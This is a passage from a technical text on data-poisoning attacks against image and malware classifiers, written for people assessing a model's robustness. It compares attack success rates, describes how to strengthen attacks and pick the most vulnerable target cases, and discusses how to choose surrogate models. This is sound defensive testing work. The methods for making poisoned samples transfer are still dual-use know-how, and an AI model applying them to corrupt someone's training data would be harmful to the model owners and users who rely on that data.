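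Geiping and colleagues proved that if the gradient of the whole training loss keeps pointing partly in the same direction as the gradient of the adversary's loss, and the steps are small enough, every step lowers the adversary's loss. The first condition is the less certain one, because the attack matches the gradients at one set of parameters, while the target model passes through many others as it trains. In a poisoned network they monitored, the average cosine similarity between the two gradients stayed positive throughout training. In a clean network it was negative for most of training, so ordinary training was pushing the target case away from the wrong label. This supports their explanation, but doesn't show that the condition will hold in other networks.

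Gradient matching was the first of these attacks to work against networks trained from scratch on the full ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. It succeeded 80% of the time against one common architecture, ResNet-18, with 0.05% of the images poisoned and no pixel changed by more than 8 on a scale of 255. The calculation took less than four hours on one graphics processor (GPU). Geiping and colleagues estimated that MetaPoison would have taken more than 500 days of GPU time.

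### How the attacks did in later tests

Schwarzschild and colleagues reran several attacks under the same conditions, with random target cases, a limit of 8 on pixel changes and 100 trials for each result on CIFAR-10. The table compares their results with the earlier ones.

| Attack | Earlier result and setting | Retest, last layer retrained | Retest, trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 100%, dogs and fish, last layer retrained | 22% | 1% |
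| Convex Polytope | 88%, rebuilt experiment, last layer retrained | 33% | 1% |
| Bullseye Polytope | – | 85% | 2% |
| MetaPoison | 40–90%, CIFAR-10 from scratch | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gradient matching | 80%, ImageNet from scratch | Not tested | 26% |

Small changes to training made the attacks much less successful. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' reconstructions of the original experiments, feature collision succeeded 92% of the time. The rate fell to 51% when they switched to a more common training algorithm and added data augmentation, which randomly crops and flips images during training. Convex Polytope's rate fell from 88% to 19%. Feature collision also depended on the exact target image, and succeeded only 7% of the time when the target was a mirror image of the one the attack had used.

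The 26% for gradient matching is an average over three architectures, only one of which the adversary knew, so it is not a white-box result. When Geiping and colleagues ran the same benchmark, their basic attack succeeded 45% of the time on the known architecture, 36% on a similar one and 8% on a third. An assessor who needs the worst case should use the 45% figure. In a separate comparison on ResNet-18, with a looser pixel limit of 16, they measured 90% for gradient matching and 43% for MetaPoison.

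Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland co-wrote the benchmark and the papers behind feature collision, Convex Polytope, MetaPoison and gradient matching. The older attacks still did poorly on the benchmark. In a newer test by a different group, Xu and colleagues ran gradient matching with the first 100 airplane pictures in the CIFAR-10 test set as targets and each of the nine other classes as the intended prediction. The attack's average success rate was 79%. It succeeded in every trial for 59% of the picture-class combinations, but in fewer than 40% of trials for 17% of them. Xu and colleagues recommend judging an attack on the hardest targets, but a model's owner has more reason to worry about the easiest ones, since an adversary may be free to choose the target.

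### When a weak attack makes a model look safe

Researchers have mistaken poor optimisation for a resistant model before. In 2017, Muñoz-González and colleagues tried to poison deep networks by differentiating through longer stretches of training. They had little success and concluded that networks seemed more resilient than other learning algorithms. Three years later, MetaPoison succeeded in up to 90% of targeted attacks. The earlier conclusion may still partly hold, because the 2017 work was about availability attacks, and MetaPoison's own availability attack raised the error by only a few percentage points.

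The ridge example can produce the same mistake. Suppose the threat statement limits $x$ to between −3 and 3, and the tester starts at −1. The poisoning gradient there is negative, so the sample moves left until it reaches −3, where the validation loss is 0.109. No small step within the limits increases the loss, so the tester reports 0.109 as the worst case. Starting at 1 would have taken the sample to 3 and a loss of 0.376. Every gradient in the first run was correct, but the run ended at a lower local maximum. Repeating the optimisation from several random starting points helps protect against this and takes little extra computation. Geiping and colleagues used eight.

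A tester can also optimise against the wrong training procedure. Geiping and colleagues' attack succeeded every time on CIFAR-10 when neither side used data augmentation. The rate fell to 33% when only the target model's training used it. When they also applied random crops and flips while optimising the poisoned images, the rate rose to 91%, so most of the apparent protection had come from leaving augmentation out of the attack.

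For a small model, an assessor can check the calculation by moving the poisoned sample slightly, retraining, and comparing the change in loss with the change predicted from the gradient. In the ridge example, moving $x$ from 1 to 1.01 gives a measured rate of change of 0.132, against the calculated 0.131. This check is rarely feasible for a deep network, because random variation between training runs can hide such a small effect. Instead, the assessor can run the attack on a published model and dataset before testing the owner's model, to see whether it reaches the published success rate. If it doesn't, a low success rate on the owner's model is only weak evidence that the model resists the attack.

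The assessor can next add optimisation steps, restarts or surrogate models and see whether the attack success rate is still rising. The assessor has to measure that rate on retrained models, because the loss that the attack minimises can be misleading. In one MetaPoison test, the loss stopped falling after about 25 steps, but the poisoned images kept getting more effective up to 200 steps. Most of MetaPoison's published results used 60 steps, so even those success rates may be too low.

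An assessor can help find out why an attack fails by loosening the adversary's limits. The assessor can first add several copies of the target case with the wrong label, which should nearly always work on a network flexible enough to memorise them. If this fails, the test probably contains an error. If it works but the clean-label attack doesn't, the assessor can allow larger pixel changes or a larger poison budget in stages. A success rate that stays near zero even with generous limits suggests that the optimisation is poor. With gradient matching, a low cosine similarity on the surrogate model also shows that the optimisation has failed. If the similarity is high there but negative while the target model trains, the poisoned samples are not transferring.

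It also makes sense to run more than one attack and count a target case as vulnerable if any of them succeeds. Gradient matching did far better than Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-10 in the from-scratch retest, but on TinyImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 44% of trials and gradient matching in 32%. With only 25 trials each, Bullseye Polytope's lead could be due to chance, but a tester who had dropped it after the CIFAR-10 result would have missed its successes on TinyImageNet.

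These checks can expose a weak attack, but passing them doesn't prove that no stronger one exists. Proving that would take a certificate that covers every permitted change to the data, like those described in *Exact Certification*. Without one, the assessor should report the highest success rate found and the attacks, steps and restarts used to find it, so that someone with a better attack can repeat the test.

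## Measuring how vulnerable the target is

A completed attack gives a model's owner a success rate for that model and a limited set of targets. The owner may also want to know whether other training settings would have lowered that rate, and which inputs an adversary could most easily get misclassified. Running the attack for every setting and input would take far too long, so researchers have looked for quantities that an assessor can calculate without running an attack.

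### Gradient size

The poisoning gradient gives a first estimate of how vulnerable a model is. Suppose an adversary starts from an ordinary sample $x$ and may move it by a vector $\delta$ of length at most $\varepsilon$. For a small move, the validation loss of the retrained model is approximately

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \delta^{\top}\nabla_x L .$$

The last term is largest when $\delta$ points in the same direction as the gradient and has the full length $\varepsilon$. A white-box adversary can therefore increase the loss by at most about $\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x L\rVert$, the step size times the norm of the gradient.

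An adversary with a surrogate model has to follow the surrogate's gradient, $\nabla_x \hat L$, and the target model's loss then rises by

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x \hat L^{\top}\,\nabla_x L}{\lVert\nabla_x \hat L\rVert} \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x L\rVert .$$

The two sides of the inequality are equal when the surrogate's and target's gradients point the same way. Otherwise, gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, determines how much of the white-box damage the adversary achieves. The limit on the right depends only on the target model. Demontis and colleagues, who derived the inequality, therefore measure a model's vulnerability by the norm of its gradient, which they call the size of the input gradients.

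The right norm for the gradient depends on how the threat statement limits the adversary. Suppose a sample has two features, the gradient of the loss is (3, 4) and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. If $\varepsilon$ limits the Euclidean length of the change, the loss can rise by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. If each feature may change by up to 0.1, which is how most image attacks limit pixels, the loss can rise by 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7. If 0.1 is the total change across both features, the adversary does best by changing only the second, which raises the loss by 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. Under a per-pixel limit, small contributions from thousands of pixels add up, so tiny, invisible changes can be enough to attack a model that has many inputs and little regularisation.

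The bound is only as good as the linear approximation. In the ridge example, the gradient at $x = -1$ is −0.015, so moving the poisoned sample two units to the left should raise the validation loss by 0.03, but the actual rise after retraining is 0.10. An assessor can rely on gradient size for small changes, or for models whose loss is nearly linear, but shouldn't report it as a guarantee. In some of Demontis and colleagues' experiments, samples calculated on a surrogate did more damage than samples calculated on the target model. They attribute this to smoother surrogates, on which the optimisation is less likely to stop at a poor local maximum.

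### What a larger penalty does

Regularisation tends to make the poisoning gradient smaller, because a strongly regularised model reacts less to any one sample. In the formula for SVMs, the gradient is proportional to the weight that training gives to the poisoned sample, and that weight is larger when regularisation is weak.

The ridge example shows both the effect and its drawback. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10, with everything else unchanged, makes the trained weight $w = (5-x)/(15+x^2)$.

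| | Penalty 1 | Penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss without the poisoned sample | 0.014 | 0.222 |
| Validation loss with it at $x = 1$ | 0.092 | 0.281 |
| Validation loss with it at $x = 3$ | 0.376 | 0.420 |
| Poisoning gradient at $x = 1$ | 0.131 | 0.070 |

The gradient at $x = 1$ falls by almost half. The training objective now curves more sharply, with a second derivative of 16 instead of 7, so the same pull moves the weight less. The pull also changes more slowly as the sample moves (1.5 instead of 2.143). These two effects are partly offset because the model fits the validation sample worse, which makes the loss more sensitive to the weight (0.75 instead of 0.429).

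The model with the larger penalty is safer as measured by gradient size. But its validation loss without poisoning is more than twice the other model's loss with the poisoned sample at $x = 1$, and it still has the higher loss when both are poisoned at $x = 3$. If the sign of the output decides the class, the penalty gives no protection, because the numerator $5 - x$ doesn't contain it and both models misclassify the validation sample once $x$ exceeds 5. An assessor comparing settings should therefore report the clean and poisoned error for each alongside the gradient.

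### White-box tests at two levels of complexity

Demontis and colleagues used four learning algorithms to test whether more complex models are more vulnerable: a linear SVM, an SVM with a kernel that allows curved boundaries, logistic regression and a ridge classifier. They trained a high-complexity version of each, with weak regularisation, and a low-complexity version, with strong regularisation. They then tested these models against white-box availability attacks.

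One task was to tell handwritten eights from nines in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. Each model had 500 clean training samples. The adversary used another 1,000 images as validation data and added up to 125 poisoned samples, or 20% of the enlarged training set. The researchers measured the error on a further 1,000 images and repeated the experiment on ten random splits of the data. The other task was to tell the person with the most pictures in Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of photographs of famous people, from five others, with 300 images each for training, validation and testing.

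On the digits, the high-complexity version of each of the four algorithms had the higher error under attack. To test whether this was chance, the researchers counted how many of the ten splits had a higher error for the high-complexity version. The table gives the p-values for 5% poisoning, each the probability of a count at least as lopsided if complexity made no difference.

| Algorithm | Digits | Faces |
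|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| SVM with curved boundaries | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Ridge classifier | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Logistic regression | below 0.01 | 0.10 |

Seven of the eight comparisons are significant at the 0.05 level, the exception being logistic regression on the faces. The test only uses which version did worse in each split, so a low p-value means the difference was consistent, but it could still be small. The face results are probably less certain than they look, because the test assumes the ten splits are independent, but each used 900 of the same 1,288 images, so they overlapped heavily.

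Within these limits, the evidence supports the claim for availability attacks on small models of these four kinds. This doesn't mean regularisation helps against every poisoned sample. When the spammer's 20% message had the wrong label, the penalty pushed the filter's boundary further in the wrong direction.

### Why gradient size can't compare algorithms

Demontis and colleagues warn against choosing an SVM over a neural network, or the reverse, because its gradients are smaller, since complexity depends on settings that mean different things in different algorithms. In their tests of attacks that alter inputs after training, the high-complexity logistic classifier had the largest gradients but wasn't the most vulnerable model.

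The size of the gradient depends on how the loss is scaled, which is one reason for caution when using it to compare algorithms. The ridge example used half the squared error as its validation loss. With the whole squared error, the gradient at $x = 1$ would be 0.262 instead of 0.131, although the model and its predictions would be the same. Two algorithms with different losses can therefore have different gradients even if they are equally vulnerable. An assessor choosing between algorithms should compare their errors after an attack.

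Demontis and colleagues compared errors and found that random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, were quite robust. So were neural networks when the poisoned samples came from strongly regularised linear surrogates. The researchers suggest that these flexible models have enough capacity to fit an outlying sample without changing how they classify the rest. A linear model has to move its whole boundary to fit the outlier.

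If that explanation is right, more capacity can make a model safer. But the evidence is weak because nobody attacked these models directly. Random forests have no gradients to follow, and an efficient availability attack on neural networks was still an open problem, so all the poisoned samples were generated using other models. The damage may have been low only because the samples transferred badly.

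The explanation also covers only availability attacks. In a targeted attack, the adversary wants the model to fit the poisoned samples while behaving the same on other inputs, so the capacity that protects those other inputs may help the adversary. In Poison Frogs, for example, the last layer had more weights than training images and could fit the poisoned image wherever its features lay. An assessor shouldn't apply a conclusion about complexity from one type of attack to the other.

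### Penalties that the owner retunes

Demontis and colleagues kept the regularisation strength constant as they added poisoned samples. Many model owners choose it again whenever they retrain, usually by testing several values on validation data. In *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023), Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues argue that tests with a constant regularisation strength make models look more vulnerable than they are.

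They put the owner's choice into the adversary's problem. With $\lambda$ for the penalty, $\mathcal{D}_p$ for the poisoned samples and $A$ for the adversary's objective, it becomes

$$\min_{\lambda} L(\mathcal{D}_{\text{val}}, w^*),\quad \max_{\mathcal{D}_p} A(\mathcal{D}_{\text{target}}, w^*) \quad \text{such that} \quad w^* \in \arg\min_w J(\mathcal{D}_{\text{tr}} \cup \mathcal{D}_p, \lambda, w).$$

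The owner picks the penalty that works best on a small set of trusted data, and the adversary picks poisoned samples knowing this. In experiments with logistic regression and neural networks on three image collections, the best penalty grew with the number of poisoned samples and offset part of the damage. A penalty fixed in advance was either too high, which reduced accuracy when there was no attack, or too low, which left the model exposed to one.

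A model with one weight shows how this works. The clean samples are (1, 1) and (2, 2), as in the ridge example, and the trusted sample is (1, 1). The adversary adds $k$ copies of the sample (1, 6), which pull the weight upwards, so that

$$w = \frac{5+6k}{5+k+\lambda}.$$

The owner wants a weight of 1, which fits the trusted sample exactly. With $k$ poisoned samples, a penalty of $5k$ gives this weight, so the best penalty is 0 without poisoning, 5 with one poisoned sample and 10 with two. If the owner left the penalty at 0, the validation loss would be 0.35 after one poisoned sample and 1.02 after two.

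Retuning can also lower the penalty. In the original ridge example, the poisoned sample (1, −1) and the penalty both pull the weight towards zero, so the owner's best choice is no penalty, which gives a loss of 0.056 instead of 0.092. The penalty should rise when poisoning pushes the parameters away from zero, as apparently happened in most of Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' tests. With a single weight, one well-chosen penalty can undo the attack completely. This can't be expected in a model with many parameters, because one penalty acts on all of them. The researchers found that separate penalties for different layers can help a neural network, and that the attack can have its strongest effect in the later layers.

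All this depends on the trusted data. If the owner takes the validation samples from the same source as the training set, the adversary may have poisoned them as well, and retuning could make things worse. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also cite earlier results on a linear SVM in which a larger regularisation penalty sometimes made outlier detectors less effective. For a realistic test, the assessor should retune the model after every change to the poisoned samples, using the same method and data as the owner would.

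### Vulnerability that comes from the data

The same algorithm with the same settings can be fragile on one dataset and robust on another. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya et al., 2023) proves that linear models can resist availability attacks without any defence if the classes lie far apart and vary little, and if the adversary can only place samples within a small region.

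The spam filter shows why separation matters. One mislabelled message at 20% moved its boundary from 5% to 14.1%, past all of the original spam at 7, 8 and 9%. If the spam had been at 17, 18 and 19% instead, the boundary would have started at 10%, and the same mislabelled message would have moved it to 13.1%, leaving all six original messages on the correct side. The algorithm, the penalty and the adversary's budget of one sample are the same in both cases.

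The lethal dose conjecture, which Wang, Levine and Feizi proposed in 2022, says that if a learner needs at least $n$ clean samples to predict accurately, a training set of $N$ samples can tolerate a number of poisoned samples proportional to $N/n$. Ignoring the constant factor, a set of 50,000 samples could tolerate about 100 poisoned ones if the task takes 500 samples to learn, but only 10 if it takes 5,000. Collecting more data of the same kind should therefore raise the number of poisoned samples the adversary needs, but not their share of the training set.

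Both results help to explain why a success rate measured on one dataset may be a poor guide to another, even if the model is the same. They don't replace gradient size as a measure of vulnerability, because an owner can usually change the penalty more easily than the task.

### Proofs and bounds for small models

For very small models, an assessor can calculate the worst case exactly. *Exact Certification* writes the permitted changes to the data, every training step and the final test as one set of equations and inequalities, and gives it to a general-purpose solver. As it runs, the solver updates both the damage done by the best attack found so far and an upper bound on the damage any permitted attack could do. When the two are equal, that attack is provably the worst possible. If time runs out first, the bound still holds but may overstate the possible damage.

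The experiments used models with a single linear layer. On one artificial dataset, with 100 training points in two interlocking half-moons, the solver could prove within an hour which attack was worst only if the adversary changed fewer than six labels. Older methods, which approximate each training step and scale to larger models, could not guarantee any accuracy above 0% on the datasets tested. The guarantees also hold only for one set of starting parameters and one order of the training samples, so an owner who retrains with a different random seed needs a new calculation.

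Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, gave up exact answers to handle larger datasets. Their adversary can change labels but can't add samples, and knows only that the owner will train a linear classifier. They define a target case's robustness as the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits all the labels and gives that case the class the adversary wants. They proved that deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly for every large dataset.

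Their tool, RobustRange, therefore calculates two bounds:

- For the lower bound, it splits the training set into small parts, solves each part exactly and adds up the results.
- For the upper bound, it adds many copies of the target case with the wrong label, trains a classifier and counts how many of the original samples that classifier gets wrong. Changing those labels would be enough.

Computing each bound took less than four minutes per target case. Across 15 datasets, the average upper bound ranged from 1% of the training labels for handwritten digits to 31% for loan applications. In one case, changing the labels of two training images made a linear classifier label a 0 as a 4. The lower bounds were less useful because they averaged less than one label on 11 of the datasets. On census data, though, the lower bound was above 500 label changes for 5% of the target cases.

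Robustness in this sense depends only on whether a suitable classifier exists, and the owner's training may not choose it. In the spam example, a boundary at 6% would fit all six original labels and let the 5.5% message through. The robustness of that target is therefore zero by Gupta and colleagues' definition, yet the actual filter puts the boundary at 5% and catches the message. The researchers' own test also shows this difference. When they changed the labels that the tool had picked and retrained, only 17% of the digits received the intended class, although the digits had the lowest upper bound. For several text datasets, at least 97% of targets received the intended class, but the tool had changed roughly a fifth or a quarter of all labels.

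The definition can also make a dataset look safer than it is, because it counts every label the new classifier gets wrong as one the adversary had to change. If no line separates the classes, any linear classifier gets some labels wrong even without an attack, so part of a high count may be ordinary noise. These bounds are useful for finding target cases that deserve a closer look, but they don't show how many changes an attack on the owner's training process would need.

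### Some target cases are much easier than others

Gupta and colleagues' bounds differ widely between target cases in the same dataset, and so do the success rates of attacks on neural networks. *MetaPoison* reported success rates for 20 airplane pictures from CIFAR-10, all with the same intended class, and found that success depended more on the particular picture than on the pair of classes. Success also varied widely across the 900 combinations of airplane picture and intended class that Xu and colleagues attacked. The average success rate was 79%, but attacks on a majority of the combinations always succeeded, while attacks on about a sixth mostly failed.

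An assessor who tests a few random target cases could therefore get almost any result. Xu and colleagues propose four measures that rank target cases by vulnerability without running an attack. Two are based on how the model classifies the target case during clean training, and two on the parameters of a trained model.

Ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) is the share of correct predictions for a target case over many training runs. An assessor trains the model $M$ times, each time for $N$ passes through the data (epochs), and checks after every epoch whether the model classifies the target case correctly. If it does so after $c_m$ of the epochs in run $m$, then

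$$\text{EPA} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_M}{MN}.$$

On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues calculated EPA as the share of correct predictions for a picture over 100 training runs of 40 epochs, or 4,000 predictions in all. A picture that the model classifies correctly early on and in every run should lie far from any decision boundary, so a few poisoned samples are unlikely to change its class. Attacks succeeded 22% of the time on a picture of a car with an EPA of 0.9988, 90% on one with an EPA of 0.6775, and 99% on one with an EPA of 0.0275. This fits the lethal dose conjecture, which holds that a picture is harder to poison if the model needs fewer training samples to classify it, as is probably the case for pictures it learns early.

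EPA requires the correct label, which an owner may not have for new inputs. The dominant prediction score (DPS) instead uses the label the model predicts most often. That label was correct for 99.55% of the 20% of test pictures with the highest scores, but for only about 80% of the whole test set. When it is wrong, the two measures can disagree badly. A picture that the model always gives the same wrong label has an EPA near 0, which marks it as easy to poison, but a DPS near 1, which marks it as hard.

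Neither of these takes into account which class the adversary wants. Poisoning distance does. It starts from clean parameters $w_c$ and the gradient $g$ of the loss on the target case with the intended label $y_p$, and finds the smallest single step that changes the prediction:

$$\min\{\eta > 0 : f(x_t;\, w_c - \eta g) = y_p\}.$$

For the spam filter and an intended class of "legitimate", the distance is 0.0021 for the 5.5% message and 0.0038 for a message with 7% sales words, which is more clearly spam. It is only 0.0034 for a 9% message, although that message lies even further from the boundary. The measure is a step size, and a step of the same size moves the parameters further when the gradient is larger. Its values are therefore easier to interpret for target cases with similar gradients.

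The last measure, the poison budget lower bound, is the minimum number of poisoned samples needed to hold the model at the parameters that the step produced. Clean samples pull the parameters back, and the poisoned samples have to cancel that pull. The bound applies only to those parameters. Other parameters might produce the same error with fewer poisoned samples, so the bound doesn't guarantee that an attack on the target case needs that many. In Xu and colleagues' results, the bound averaged between 0.04% and 0.34% of the training set, well below the attacks' 1% budget, so it couldn't rule out any attack, though it could still be used to rank the target cases.

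### How well the measures predict success

To test EPA, Xu and colleagues took the 50 pictures with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest from each CIFAR-10 class and ran 72,000 attacks on them. For airplanes, gradient matching succeeded 47.28% of the time on the high-EPA pictures and 93.83% on the low-EPA ones.

Part of that difference could be an artefact. The clean model usually misclassifies pictures with a very low EPA, and if it already predicts the class the adversary wants, the attack counts as a success even though the poison changed nothing. In a separate comparison, Xu and colleagues removed 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of picture and intended class for this reason, but they don't mention doing so for the airplane figures. Even if all 1,135 belonged to low-EPA pictures and a quarter of the airplane attacks in that group were successes of this kind, the rest would still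 have succeeded about 92% of the time. The difference also remained in a test with a retrained last layer, which used only pictures that the clean model had classified correctly at the end of all 100 runs.

| Test | High EPA | Low EPA |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs, gradient matching, budget 1% | 96% | 99% |
| Dogs, gradient matching, budget 0.1% | 26% | 66% |
| Another architecture (VGG-13), intended class bird, gradient matching | 22% | 100% |
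| Last layer retrained, feature collision | 1% | 28% |
| Last layer retrained, Bullseye Polytope | 50% | 95% |

The dog results show that EPA distinguishes target cases only when the attack is neither too strong nor too weak. With a budget of 1%, nearly every attack on a dog picture worked. But a bigger budget doesn't make all target cases equally vulnerable. In another test, raising the budget from 1% to 5% raised the success rate on ten high-EPA pictures only from 64% to 73%, while attacks on ten low-EPA pictures already succeeded 70% of the time with a budget of 0.1%.

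The model's final confidence in the correct label is a poor substitute for the 100 training runs, because a more confident prediction can be easier to change. Xu and colleagues checked this on airplanes, with bird as the intended class. The attack succeeded 47% of the time on high-EPA pictures, which had an average confidence of 0.9985, and 91% of the time on pictures with a somewhat lower EPA but a confidence of 0.9999.

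EPA is much less informative for ordinary pictures than for the extremes. On 200 randomly chosen airplanes, its correlation with the success rate was −0.144 for gradient matching and −0.511 for Bullseye Polytope, so a linear relationship with EPA accounts for only 2% and 26% of the variation. For DPS, the correlations were −0.095 and −0.390 respectively. Xu and colleagues take the consistent sign as evidence that DPS is a reliable substitute for EPA, but with 200 pictures a correlation of −0.095 could easily be due to chance. For gradient matching, at least, neither measure is much use for predicting how vulnerable a typical picture is.

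Poisoning distance and the budget bound were moderately good at identifying the easiest intended class. For each of the ten true classes, Xu and colleagues compared the intended classes with the highest and lowest attack success rates. Ship pictures, for example, had an average poisoning distance of 0.085 for the easiest class, where 93% of attacks succeeded, and 0.119 for the hardest, where 67% did. Each measure ordered the two correctly for eight of the ten true classes, and both got horses wrong. These were averages over many pictures, and individual pictures varied a lot, so the measures are less dependable for a single target case.

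EPA failed to predict vulnerability on TinyImageNet. Xu and colleagues tried two intended classes and two attacks, and in three of the four combinations the low-EPA pictures were the hardest to poison. Gradient matching had a success rate of 66% against high-EPA pictures and 25% against low-EPA ones for one intended class, and 78% and 53% for the other. They attribute this to underfitting: with only 500 training images per class, the model's predictions during training were too erratic to be informative. Another reason may be that a picture the model often misclassifies could be close to several of the other 199 classes without being close to the one the adversary wants, which is less likely with only ten classes.

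The measures differ greatly in how much computation they need. On CIFAR-10, calculating the poisoning distance to all nine other classes took 1.3 seconds per image for a trained model, and the budget bound took about 30 seconds. EPA needs many complete training runs, though the same runs can be reused for every target case. If the owner's task resembles CIFAR-10, it makes sense to rank the test set by EPA and run full attacks on some cases from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking. If the success rates don't rise towards the bottom, the assessor should drop the ranking and choose a larger number of target cases at random.

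These measures suit the phone maker's malware classifier less well. A linear SVM ends up with nearly the same parameters in every run, so repeated training would add little. Poisoning distance takes less computation to try, but nobody has tested it on that kind of model. The maker also can't calculate either measure for the real target, an app that the adversary hasn't released yet. The adversary can, and one who has written several malicious apps could use the measures to choose the app that is easiest to get accepted. The maker should therefore run its attacks on many known malicious apps and focus on the success rate among the easiest.

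## Choosing surrogate models for the test

The phone maker's testers have access to the classifier they are testing, but the adversary in their threat statement doesn't. To imitate that adversary, they train a surrogate using only what the adversary would have under that statement, and use the surrogate alone to calculate the poisoned apps. Then they add those apps to the real training set, retrain the real classifier and check whether it accepts the target case. If the attack fails, the testers need to find out whether the classifier resists poisoning or the surrogate was a poor substitute for it.

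### How much of the damage transfers

An adversary who follows the surrogate's gradient achieves only part of the white-box damage, and gradient alignment, $R$, measures how large that part is. With $\nabla\hat L$ for the surrogate's poisoning gradient and $\nabla L$ for the target model's, the result that Demontis and colleagues derived becomes a product of the step size, the length of the target model's gradient and the alignment:

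$$\Delta L \approx \varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla L\rVert\,R, \qquad R = \frac{\nabla\hat L^{\top}\,\nabla L}{\lVert\nabla\hat L\rVert\,\lVert\nabla L\rVert}.$$

Alignment is 1 for a white-box adversary. A value of 0 means the step has almost no effect on the target model, and a negative value means the step lowers the loss the adversary wanted to raise.

The table gives some examples for samples with two features and a step of 0.1.

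| Target model's gradient | Surrogate's gradient | Alignment | Rise in loss | White-box maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | (3, 4) | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| (4, 3) | (0, 5) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| (4, 3) | (3, −4) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Even a perfect surrogate can raise the loss of the model in the last row by only 0.10, because that model's gradient is a fifth as long as the more vulnerable model's. A surrogate with an alignment of 0.60 raises the more vulnerable model's loss by three times as much. The target's vulnerability can therefore matter more than the surrogate's quality, provided that both targets use the same algorithm and loss, so that their gradient sizes are comparable.

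The calculation changes with the limit in the threat statement. If the adversary may change each feature by up to 0.1, only the signs of the surrogate's gradient matter, and the surrogate with gradient (3, 4) achieves the full white-box damage of 0.70. If 0.1 is the total change across both features, an adversary using this surrogate changes the second feature, which raises the loss by 0.30, whereas changing the first would have raised it by 0.40. The same surrogate achieves 96%, 100% or 75% of the possible damage, depending on the limit.

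### Surrogates that depend on their training sample

An adversary who collects different data from the owner gets a somewhat different surrogate, and some learning algorithms are more sensitive to this than others. Demontis and colleagues measure the sensitivity by the variance of the surrogate's loss over training sets $\mathcal{D}$ drawn from the same source:

$$V = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\hat L^2\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\hat L\big]^2 .$$

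For poisoning, $\hat L$ is the surrogate's validation loss after training with the poisoned sample. If $V$ is large, the best position for that sample on one surrogate may be poor on another, and there is little reason to expect it to work on the target model.

The ridge example shows how regularisation affects $V$. Suppose three adversaries each train a surrogate on two clean samples and the poisoned sample (1, −1). All three have the clean sample (2, 2), but because of noise, the label of their other clean sample, at $x = 1$, is 0.5, 1 or 1.5. With a penalty of 1, the three validation losses are 0.125, 0.092 and 0.064, and their variance $V$ is 0.00063. With a penalty of 10, the losses are 0.305, 0.281 and 0.258, and $V$ is 0.00037. The larger penalty raises the losses but brings them closer together.

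Like gradient size, $V$ depends on how the algorithm scales its loss, so an assessor should compare $V$ only between surrogates that use the same algorithm. Alignment doesn't depend on this scaling, because multiplying a loss by a constant leaves the angle between the gradients unchanged.

### Simple surrogates or matched ones

Most research on transfer concerns attacks on test inputs, which alter the input to a trained model and leave its training data unchanged. For these attacks, Demontis and colleagues found that strongly regularised surrogates transferred better on average. To distinguish handwritten eights from nines, they trained each target model on 5,900 images and each surrogate on another 5,900, without querying the target. They compared a low-complexity and a high-complexity surrogate for each of five algorithms. The low-complexity surrogate transferred significantly better, in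 the statistical sense, for all five. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the images did about as well. The main findings also held for Android malware.

Demontis and colleagues explain that simple models learn smoother functions, which vary less with the training data. A weakly regularised surrogate fits chance patterns in its own training set, so an adversary who follows its gradient may exploit features that the target model does not use.

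Poisoning gave a different result. The researchers calculated poisoned digits on the same eight kinds of model as in their white-box tests, then used them against models of those kinds as well as random forests and neural networks. The best surrogate was usually one that matched the target model's complexity. They therefore advise a poisoner to find out how strongly the owner regularises the target model and to regularise the surrogate to the same degree.

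They attribute the difference to the poisoning loss, which varied little between training sets for most of their classifiers. A smoother surrogate therefore had less of an advantage, and alignment mattered more. Alignment tended to be best when the surrogate and target had similar regularisation. One possible reason, based on the poisoning gradient, is that the regularisation penalty affects how far a poisoning sample moves the parameters, and affects some parameters more than others.

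For example, suppose a model has two parameters. The training objective has a curvature of 9 along one and 1 along the other, and a penalty of $\lambda$ adds $\lambda$ to both. If each feature of the poisoned sample pulls on one parameter, and all the pulls are equally strong, the poisoning gradient points in the direction

$$\left(\frac{1}{9+\lambda},\; \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\right).$$

With a penalty of 1, this is (0.1, 0.5), so the adversary should mostly change the second feature. With a penalty of 100, the two components are nearly equal. If the owner uses a penalty of 1, the alignment is 1 for a surrogate with the same penalty, 0.95 for one with a penalty of 10, and 0.85 for one with a penalty of 100.

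Matching the surrogate's complexity to the target's did not always work best. Low-complexity logistic and ridge surrogates seemed to transfer better to linear classifiers, whatever the target's complexity. High-complexity SVM surrogates transferred better on average than low-complexity ones, even though their loss varied more. These were all availability attacks, so the phone maker can't assume that the same holds for its targeted attack.

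The surrogate also affects how easily a person can spot poisoned samples. Changes to poisoned digits were barely visible when the surrogate was a high-complexity SVM, but obvious when it was a low-complexity one. Comparing surrogates only by the error their samples cause may therefore lead to choosing one whose samples a person would reject.

### When the surrogate shows no effect, and when it beats the white-box attack

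On the photographs of faces, Demontis and colleagues found no significant difference between the average transfer rates of low-complexity and high-complexity surrogates. The p-values were 0.75 for linear SVMs and ridge classifiers, 0.21 for logistic regression and 0.11 for SVMs with curved boundaries. Demontis and colleagues suggest the small training sets of 300 images may be the reason.

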